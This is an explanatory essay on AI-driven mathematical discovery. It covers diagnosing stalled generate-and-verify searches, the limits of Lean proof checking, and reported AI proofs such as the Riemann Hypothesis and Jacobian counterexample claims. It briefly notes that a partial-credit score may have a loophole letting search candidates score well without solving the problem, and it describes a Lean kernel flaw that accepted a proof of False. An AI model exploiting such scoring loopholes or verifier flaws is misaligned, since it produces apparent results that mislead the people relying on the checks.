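Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. Scoring by distance to the exit solved it in 3 of 40, and selecting robots at random solved it in 4 of 40. On an easier maze, distance scoring and novelty search both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about a third as many attempts.

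Novelty search depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, it succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 2 of 100. A robot in the open maze could keep finding new places by wandering off in slightly different directions, whereas in the closed maze it soon had to learn to get around walls to do anything new.

Other researchers found the same weakness. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, Cuccu and Gomez (2011) found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for the ordinary score on a task with a much larger space of solutions. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) describes how a search for novelty alone can spend most of its resources in regions that never lead to a good solution. According to *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations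 in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014), measuring novelty by features unrelated to the task can have the same effect.

The number of measurements doesn't determine whether a space is too large. Lehman and Stanley also recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, which gave 400 numbers instead of 2, and novelty search in the closed maze did about as well as before. It did much worse, with 11 successes in 40 runs, when they described behaviour only by distance to the exit. That description treated robots in different parts of the maze as the same. Choosing what counts as different therefore requires some knowledge of the problem.

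Most later methods combine novelty with the ordinary score. Cuccu and Gomez used novelty to keep the population varied while the ordinary score guided the search. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) counts novelty only for candidates above a minimum score and gives all others zero. This keeps the search out of unpromising regions, but it would not have helped with the palindrome problem, where no candidate scored above zero.

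Systems that use LLMs can also record the reasons for a temporary setback. Ellis and Castro describe Engram, in which each LLM agent reads a summary of what earlier agents tried and why. In one case, the cost of its design rose from $772 to $1,104 before falling to $644. A mechanism that kept only the cheapest design would probably have discarded the $1,104 one, but the summary gave the next agent a reason to continue with it.

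### Diagnosing a stalled search step by step

Suppose a team has run the palindrome search 20 times and every run has scored zero. The easiest first step is to read and run a random sample of perhaps 50 rejected programs. If most of them crash or run out of time, the team should fix that before anything else. If one produces a valid short path, the verifier has a bug. If nearly all are copies of one idea, the team should suspect the mechanism first. If they are varied and fail in different ways or by different amounts, as Ellis and Castro found, the score leaves out useful information.

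The next step is to change the generator and keep everything else the same. If the new generator scores above zero, the old one was at least part of the problem. If it also scores zero, the team has learned little, because a cliff gives a weak generator and a nearly successful one the same score. Ellis and Castro tried ten generators on this problem and could not distinguish between them.

The team can then return to the original generator and change the mechanism. An improvement would show that the generator could do better with different prompts. If several mechanisms stop at the same score above zero, the generator is more likely to be the limit. This test is also weak if the scores stay at zero, because no mechanism can select the better of two candidates with equal scores.

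An easy way to run this test is to change only the advice in the prompt. Researchers had spent months looking for 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, and had found only 110. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that the best sets were probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edge, and it found 112 within a few days.

In the palindrome search, the sample of rejected programs already suggests adding partial credit. It is probably better to give this credit only to legal paths that are already palindromes, based on the share of cells they visit. Giving it to other paths could easily mislead the search, because visiting every cell is simple if the moves needn't form a palindrome, and turning such a path into a palindrome may mean starting again. The team can first apply the new score to the stored programs, which needs no new LLM calls.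 If nearly all of them still get the same score, the team needs a different measure.

If the new score separates them sensibly, the team can run the search again, still using the original check to decide what counts as a solution. If the search then finds valid paths, that would show that the old score had been holding it back. If coverage rises to 95% and stops there, the team should test changes to the generator and the mechanism again, because those tests now give useful results. If coverage reaches 100% but no path passes the original check, the new score may have a loophole, since partial credit creates more ways to score well without solving the problem.

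Each of these comparisons needs repeated runs. Ellis and Castro aim for at least five per set-up. They add more if the final scores fall into groups more than 15 points apart, until each group contains at least three runs. An average can hide such groups. When packing scores clustered at 44 and 72, the mean was 58, a score no run received.

Five runs can miss a rare success. On the packing problem, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored above zero in only 4 of 20 runs, though some of those runs scored above 66. At that rate, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all score zero, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. When two set-ups are compared with five runs each, it is good evidence of a real difference if every run of one beats every run of the other, because the chance of this is only 1 in 126 if they are equally good. A slightly higher median is not good evidence of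 a difference.

Finally, the team should extend a few runs to several times their original length. If they keep improving, the original runs were too short. If they don't improve, and neither a new generator nor a new mechanism helps, the search may be saturated or the target may be impossible. Trying to prove that nothing better exists may then be more useful than another thousand runs.

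## Checking that an accepted result is the one that was wanted

When a search ends with a candidate that passes, the team has to find out exactly what has passed. Even a proof assistant can accept a correct proof of a theorem other than the one the team wanted.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, provided the kernel has no bug that lets an invalid step through. Freer and Subramanian (2026) note in *Lean* that nobody has to trust the proof itself, so it doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote it.

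Most of a long formal proof therefore needs no human review. A team at Anthropic used Claude to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and Claude agents wrote the rest in eleven days. If an agent had defined an intermediate concept badly, the final theorem would be unaffected, because that concept doesn't occur in it. A reviewer has to understand only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which here are whole numbers, addition and powers. Small details in the statement still matter, because without the word "positive" the theorem is false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ.

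The kernel's acceptance of a proof does not settle whether the statement means what its author intended, whether the proof relies on extra assumptions, or whether the software worked properly. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) calls the difference between the intended statement and the formal one the "semantic gap".

### Wrongly formalised problems

Some gaps come from Lean's conventions. If n is a natural number, Lean rounds 1/n down to a natural number, so 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 are all 0. This can make a hard claim about a sum of reciprocals trivial. Another common mistake is a condition that nothing satisfies. Lean accepts a proof that every even prime above 2 is divisible by 10, because there are no such primes.

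These mistakes are common even in material that people have used for years. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing Lean statements, cites a 2025 study of miniF2F, a standard set of 488 competition-style problems. In that study, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh compared the formal and informal statements and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. Many of the discrepancies only made a problem easier, for example by giving away the answer a contestant would have to find, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the formal statements were false or meaningless.

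Problem 124 in the online catalogue of Erdős problems shows how such a gap can make an open problem appear solved. The problem is to determine which numbers are sums of powers of given bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, with each power of each base used at most once. Each base must be at least 3, and the sum of 1/(d − 1) over all bases d must be at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, this sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

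| | Conjecture of Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li (1996) | Version that was formalised and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed powers | Exponents from k upwards, for any chosen k ≥ 1 | Exponents from 0 upwards |
| Common factors | No number above 1 divides all the bases | No condition |
| Claim | Every sufficiently large number is such a sum | Every sufficiently large number is such a sum |

In late 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the formal version to Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, and Aristotle proved it. The proof is short. An exponent of 0 gives the number 1, so each base contributes a 1. Now take any larger power x on the list. If dᵐ is the largest power of the base d below x, the powers of d below x add up to

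1 + d + ... + dᵐ = (dᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1),

because dᵐ⁺¹ is at least x. Adding this up over all bases gives at least x − 1. So when we add the powers to the list in increasing order, each new one is at most 1 more than the total of the earlier ones, and no gap can open up. If the earlier powers give every number from 0 to S, adding x gives every number from 0 to S + x. Every whole number is therefore such a sum, not just every sufficiently large one.

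The argument needs the 1s, so it fails for the 1996 conjecture, where exponents start at 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 then give the powers 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, which can't produce 5, 8 or 15. The condition on common factors also becomes necessary, because the bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 meet the condition on the sum but now give only multiples of 3.

Erdős restated the problem in 1997 without the condition on common factors, and he left it unclear whether he meant to allow an exponent of 0. The catalogue included the easier reading as a separate question. Aristotle answered that question correctly, and the Lean translation wasn't really at fault, but the proof left the 1996 conjecture open.

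### Reading the statement and its definitions

Reviewing the statement first makes sense, because every other check is wasted if it is wrong. A good example is Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he released on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean with no readable version. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

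The statement, by contrast, is short. In Mathlib, it is:

for every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, if s is not −2, −4, −6, ... and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The American Institute of Mathematics states the hypothesis slightly differently in a Lean file of open problems, as a claim about zeros whose real part is between 0 and 1. To see that the two versions are equivalent, a reviewer has to know that the only other zeros are −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians proved long ago. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the condition s ≠ 1 keeps the artificial value at 1 from affecting the hypothesis.

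Next, a reviewer needs to check the definition of ζ. Mathlib's construction is technical, but the reviewer can rely on two theorems in the library instead. One states that ζ(s) equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ... whenever the real part of s is above 1, and the other states that ζ is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so Mathlib's ζ must be the right one.

Some earlier claims failed this check. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a Lean proof that a condition was equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, a reader pointed to a comment in the code that described its zeta function as a stub, or a stand-in for the real definition. Lean can check every step of a proof about a stand-in, but the result has no bearing on the hypothesis.

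Alpöge's proof used the existing Mathlib statement, which Loeffler and Stoll had described in their 2025 paper. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that experts had reviewed this definition and that the checkers first compared the proved theorem with it. This comparison is necessary because a large release could contain a different definition under the same name. The checkers used two independent comparison tools and found an exact match, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

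The proof also covers what Alpöge called the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a name mathematicians use for claims of different strength. The verified theorem is only about Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. People have extended the hypothesis to other L-functions.

Authors can make this review easier. *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) puts its main statements in five short files and their proofs in separate files, so a reader can study the statements without opening the proofs.

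### Listing the axioms

Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. *Hilbert functions over the exterior algebra and f-vectors in higher rank III* (2026) names the three that Mathlib uses throughout. They concern when two propositions count as equal, whether elements can be chosen from non-empty collections, and how objects behave when a definition treats them as the same. If a proof contains a gap marked "sorry", the list also includes a special axiom for it.

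For the five main theorems in Alpöge's release, the list contains only those three, so no file assumed the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom.

Each extra axiom needs its own review, though a longer list isn't necessarily a bad sign. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) openly assumes two results from the literature as axioms, so a reader has to trust those results and their translation into Lean. It also uses two axioms that let compiled programs carry out 25 large finite computations outside the kernel.

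The list of axioms doesn't show assumptions made in the theorem's statement. The paper on Hilbert functions marks some of its results as proved only under an assumption taken from an earlier paper. That assumption is part of the formal statement, as in "if A, then B", so the axiom list looks the same as it would for an unconditional theorem, and only someone who reads the statement will notice the assumption.

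### Rerunning the proof in other kernels

*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) shows why it matters which part of the software does the checking. It proves that 23 multiplications are the minimum for multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2. The proof required about 478,000 processor hours, and its first version used native_decide, a Lean feature that runs a compiled program and accepts the answer without a kernel check.

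Lean finds the compiled program by name and doesn't check that it was built from the current definition. Using a toy program left over from an earlier version of its definition, the team got Lean to accept a proof of False, from which any statement follows. They didn't use this flaw in their result, and they also produced a second proof in which the kernel evaluates every step.

For Alpöge's proof, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities on 21 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes it at length. The statement certifies both the formal hypothesis and its proof. The communities ran Lean's official kernel, two checkers called con-leche and con-ron, and other tools written in different programming languages.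 They checked an export that contains the proof but no executable code. A Lean source file can run programs while Lean reads it, so a malicious file could interfere with the check.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own log of checks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, and that the checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in about 3. A third checker, lean4lean, hit its step limit on five files but accepted them once the limit was raised. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a rebuild on an isolated machine exactly reproduced the 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof. On 22 November, two more runs with the official kernel were still in progress, though that kernel had already accepted every file separately.

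### Testing the statement

A formal statement can look right and still be wrong, so the next step is to derive known consequences from it. One of the many known consequences of the Riemann Hypothesis is that for x of at least 2,657, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral li(x), by less than √x × ln x / (8π). For x = 1,000,000, there are 78,498 primes, the estimate is about 78,628, and the allowed difference is about 550. If nobody can derive such consequences from the formal statement, it may be too weak. If it leads to a bound that a table of primes contradicts, something is wrong. Sutherland ran a test of this kind and used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

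A formal statement can also be tested on cases where the answer is known. For Erdős problem 124, the obvious test is a set of bases with a common factor, such as 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. Someone who knows the 1996 conjecture expects the statement to fail for these bases, but the formal version holds, so it is a different problem. It also helps to look for at least one object that meets all the conditions of a theorem, because if no such object exists, the theorem is true whatever it concludes.

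Language models can do a first check of whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a model solved nine open conjectures, and describes how the researchers reviewed the accompanying Lean files. One model translated each formal statement literally into English, with instructions to preserve any mistakes. A separate judge compared the translation with the original and listed differences, such as a missing condition or a changed conclusion. This can catch a condition dropped from a single statement, but the judge needs the problem's original source. Comparing the formal version of problem 124 with the catalogue's wording wouldn't have helped, because the catalogue also stated the easier question.

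The last step is to ask an expert in the field whether the problem solved is the one people care about. For the Riemann Hypothesis, this check had largely happened before the proof existed, because the definition had been public and in use since at least 2025. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the result is right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

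### What is known about the Riemann proof

The available accounts of the ideas come from Alpöge's four-page note, which thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length, and from people who studied the code. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about equations over finite number systems.

Stepanov's trick is to construct a polynomial that is zero many times at each point he wants to count. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with repetition, so if each point is a zero repeated at least M times, there are at most D/M points. One checks for repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

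Alpöge's substitute is a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for one repetition. The target is a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, where each power of a prime p contributes ln p. The sum is close to X, and the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to an error of about √X, apart from logarithmic factors. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand for X = 1,000,000.

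The proof became much shorter within days. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a 76,000-line version. It keeps the five main theorems and passed independent checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 15-step explanation that connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. A whole number divisible by a million can't be smaller than a million unless it is zero, and a conflict of this kind eventually gives the exponent 1/2.

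AI wrote much of the two much longer versions, which have 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and no independent reviewer had checked them in full by the beginning of December. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted a six-page note on the core of the argument. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the note as the first accessible account.

The company Axiom Math has also announced an extension to a wider class of zeta functions. An independent check confirmed that its Lean files compile and rely on exactly three declared extra axioms. Someone still has to confirm that those axioms match the published theorems they stand for, so this result is much less well supported than Alpöge's.

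The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the prize requires that a proof be published in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it.

### The objections of DeMillo and Lipton

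The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) think this whole approach to proof is mistaken. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, they renew an argument they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. They criticise OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October and don't discuss Alpöge's proof.

DeMillo and Lipton first object that nobody can be sure the specification is right. Leonhard Euler claimed that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 4. Euler had no definition that excluded these shapes, and mathematicians took about a century to find a good one. DeMillo and Lipton argue that an AI system can similarly misread a conjecture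 and then give a flawless proof of the wrong statement.

Problem 124 shows that they are right about the danger, but their example also shows a benefit of formalisation. Lean would have rejected a proof of Euler's formula for a definition that includes picture frames, so the first person to try formalising the proof would have found the missing condition. But Lean cannot check whether a narrower definition, under which the proof works, still covers the solids that people had in mind.

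Their second objection is that checking proofs with software leads to an infinite regress, because something then has to check the software. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that reading a program's source code isn't enough to trust it, because the compiler that translates it may be compromised. They also describe a series of faults found in 2026 in Lean, which accepted several invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. The independent checker nanoda missed the errors too.

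The kernel checks the finished proof wherever it came from, so DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to include the language model's reasoning among the things a reader must trust. Their argument from the faults in Lean is much better. The usual reply, which Hindustan Times also gives, is that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

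That reply holds only to the extent that the kernels are independent. Suppose each of three kernels has a one in a thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that all three accept it is one in a billion. But if there is also a one in ten thousand chance that they share a design mistake that makes them all accept it, the combined risk is about one in ten thousand, and a fourth kernel of the same design would hardly reduce it. The nanoda failure was apparently a shared mistake of this kind.

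The checks on Alpöge's proof went further. According to the joint statement, con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. These formal proofs still leave something to check. If such a checker accepts everything Lean's axioms can prove, a proof that it never errs also shows that those axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms can't prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent, so the proof has to assume something more. But a few explicit assumptions and a small program are far easier to examine than 17 million lines.

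Checking a proof with more kernels does not show that the formal statement is the one that was wanted. Aristotle's proof leaves the 1996 conjecture open no matter how many kernels accept it.

DeMillo and Lipton's third objection is that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct, and that it doesn't function as a proof at all. Events since Alpöge's release count against this. Because the theorem had passed its checks, people had good reason to spend time on the code, and within two weeks they had shortened it and extracted several explanations. People are less likely to put the same effort into each of hundreds of results about less famous problems, so the objection is stronger for those results.

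The specification problem is also worse for such results. The Riemann Hypothesis needs only concepts that Mathlib already had, but many research problems need new ones. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* gives the example of a stationary integral varifold, a generalised kind of surface, which its Lean files could not express directly. Someone then has to write new definitions or state a reduced version of the problem, and a reviewer has to read all of it. DeMillo and Lipton suggest that AI companies choose one result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer the audience's questions about the definitions. For a new definition, an hour of such questions is probably more useful than checking the proof with another kernel.

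## Judging whether a discovery went beyond what was already within reach

A correct proof of the intended statement may still contain little that is new. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle formalised them in Lean. One of these, problem 397, had appeared on a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and was solved with known methods.

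### Questions to ask of a claimed discovery

Five questions help to establish how far a system went beyond existing mathematics:

1. Was the result, or most of it, already in the literature?
2. Who chose the problem, and what hints did the system get?
3. How many attempts failed, on this problem and on others?
4. Does the argument combine known methods or introduce a new one?
5. Did a loop with an automatic verifier find it, or a model reasoning in prose?

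Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, warns that people announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost or the amount of human help. A list of announced successes can show where people have been looking, but not how often they failed. For example, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 resolved problems from papers that made substantial use of AI, and 14 of them are Erdős problems.

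One team used AI to screen 700 conjectures that the Erdős catalogue listed as open, and counted 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 were solutions that the system found in the literature, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open.

The question about the verifier matters because a proof a model wrote in prose is only indirect evidence about generate-and-verify systems. Prose is also harder to check. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined drafts from their failed Lean searches, they found that several relied on nonexistent theorems presented as established results. Lean rejects a finished proof with such a gap, but in a prose proof a human reader has to notice it.

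### Success rates on open problems

The best evidence comes from studies that report every problem they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed such a study to fill gaps in earlier evidence. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős catalogue, chose from the 652 problems that were still open, including only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

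| Study and system | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve | 67, some already solved | Matched the best known result in most cases, improved it in several, missed it in others |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, strongest Lean agent | 353 Erdős statements | 9 settled (2.5%) |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, strongest Lean agent | 492 conjectures on integer sequences | 44 proved (8.9%) |
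| Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra | 68 selected Erdős conjectures | 2 settled (2.9%) |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, four other models | The same 68 | None |

For some of the 67 problems, the best known result is already the best possible, so AlphaEvolve could at most match it. Georgiev and colleagues also included problems they had tried only briefly, so when AlphaEvolve fell short, it may not always have had a fair chance.

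The nine Erdős results look less impressive on closer reading. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that they belong to seven problems, of which only four were clearly resolved. Whether a fifth, problem 741, was resolved depends on which meaning of "density" Erdős intended. The agent settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138, so both remain open.

The simplest agent succeeded on the same nine, but Tsoukalas and colleagues didn't test it on the rest of the 353, so its success rate on the full set is unknown. It could be lower or higher than 2.5%.

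In *FrontierMath Erdős*, each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access or human help, and had to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures. One, problem 126, concerns the primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown there are always at least about log n such primes, and Astra proved there are at least about √n.

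Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It settled five of the 68 conjectures in total, which cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture settled. It succeeded in all six attempts on problem 74 and all four on problem 126, so its lead over the other models probably wasn't luck. On two other problems, it succeeded in only one of three attempts.

Astra never settled 63 of the conjectures. It made two to five attempts at each of 56 of these, and all 172 attempts failed. Three failures on one problem are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%, so the results are weak evidence about any particular problem. But the average success rate across all 56 is probably below 2%, at least with budgets of this size.

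The failures also don't show that Astra lacked the mathematical idea, because gaps in mathlib may have used up its budget.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. He used a square grid to get many such pairs. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1.

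Some numbers can be written as a sum of two squares in many more ways, but using them requires a larger grid. The count therefore grows faster than n but more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. Erdős conjectured that this upper limit holds for every arrangement of points.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof, followed by separate assessments from all nine authors. The grid points correspond to numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The model replaced this number system with a sequence of more complicated ones of increasing degree f.

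The number of points, n, and the number of unit distances both grow exponentially with f. For instance, if there were 100ᶠ points and 110ᶠ pairs at unit distance, the number of pairs would be about n^1.02 for every f. The actual exponent is much closer to 1, about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the simplified proof, but any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture.

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build suitable sequences of number systems, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument. The new step was to let the degree grow while keeping the relevant primes fixed. Will Sawin explains that people were likely to miss this step because, in any single number system, the natural version of Erdős's construction gives exactly Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would help.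 Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it too hard to control.

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts already know. Suppose the shortest set of hints that would let an expert find the proof is k bits long, and the expert then needs time t. The difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to let the degree increase. If each hint were ten bits long, there would be about a billion combinations.

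Gowers says he is speculating, and Sawin doubted that the hint about the degree would be enough to finish the proof. Still, the amount of hinting a proof would need is a reasonable way to compare discoveries. Gowers suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of the related distinct distances problem would need a much longer set of hints, because it brought several surprising ideas into the subject.

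According to Gowers, nobody helped the model after giving it the problem. Melanie Matchett Wood adds that the result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, and that the model's paper failed to cite closely related work. She believes a group with the same expertise as the nine authors would have found a counterexample in about the same time. But without the model's proof, nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

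The proof was therefore within reach of existing methods, but well beyond what specialists had achieved with them. The model wrote it in prose and mathematicians checked it, so the result doesn't directly test a loop with an automatic verifier.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps made of polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never flattens anything, and the conjecture says that another polynomial map must then undo it. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, crediting Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

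(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives a short check. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to all three.

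The counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture is an ideal target for a generate-and-verify system because it is tiny and easy to check. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within about a day.

A blind search would still have been hopeless. The map has only 16 terms when multiplied out, but polynomials of the same degrees can have up to 239. With whole-number coefficients from −12 to 12, there are about 10³³⁴ such maps. Something must have narrowed the search enormously, and it's hard to say how much of the narrowing came from Claude. Alpöge's announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map. In September, Adamczewski and Bloom listed the counterexample among recent AI results for which the prompts,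 the failed attempts and the extent of human guidance were generally unclear.

Gao (2026) recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that one mathematician found an infinite family of counterexamples the day after the discovery, and another found a geometric explanation three days after that. The map moves along the tangent lines of a curve. A point in the plane can lie on several tangents, as a point outside a circle lies on two, so the map can reach the same place in more than one way. Gao extended the idea to every dimension above two, with help from Claude on the proofs. The two-dimensional case is still open.

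Tangent lines are classical geometry, so the counterexample seems to have needed no new theory. But the combination was new and useful beyond the original example. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that a few simple properties explain which terms appear in the map, but the coefficients remain unexplained.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. Its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated a construction the other two used. The Indian Express reports that 300 of the remaining 719 main results, about 42%, have been formalised in Lean.

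Three withdrawals don't establish an error rate, because people had hardly begun to read the manuscripts. The manuscripts also don't amount to 722 independent discoveries, because if one is wrong, related ones may be wrong too. A success rate can't be calculated from a collection of finished papers, because it leaves out the problems on which the models failed.

The 42% is the share that passed a formal check, and we can't tell from it whether Lean guided the search or only checked the result afterwards. The proof that Lean checked may even differ from the argument in the paper. The Indian Express describes a preprint that makes this criticism of OpenAI's earlier claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

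It is too early to say how original the collection is. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (November 2026) describes mathematicians around the world as still trying to digest it. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes". His comment suggests some of the results matter a great deal to the people working on those problems, but it doesn't show which methods were new.

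A random sample would be more representative than a few famous results. Experts could pick 30 of the 372 families at random and check whether each result was already known and whether its method was new. If they found none of the 30 in the literature, the share of known results among all 372 would probably be below 10%. The public presentation that DeMillo and Lipton propose would test only the result the company chose.

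### Testing the AlphaEvolve team's judgement

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics. People had missed these constructions because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so long. They thought AlphaEvolve was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

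This still stands as a judgement of AlphaEvolve, since the later results came from other systems. The unit distance problem shows why a different approach was necessary. With an exponent of 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, n must have about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the guaranteed number of pairs reaches twice n. AlphaEvolve could not detect that advantage by scoring actual points, so finding it takes reasoning about all values of n at once.

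Applying this judgement to all generate-and-verify systems is harder, because almost any result can seem to have been within reach once someone has explained it. Tsimerman warns against this kind of hindsight in his comments on the unit distance proof. A fair test has to record what experts thought beforehand. In April 2026, a month before OpenAI announced the disproof, Bloom put the unit distance conjecture on a list of the top ten Erdős problems. He also recorded his expectation that solutions to the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* would very probably contain important new ideas.

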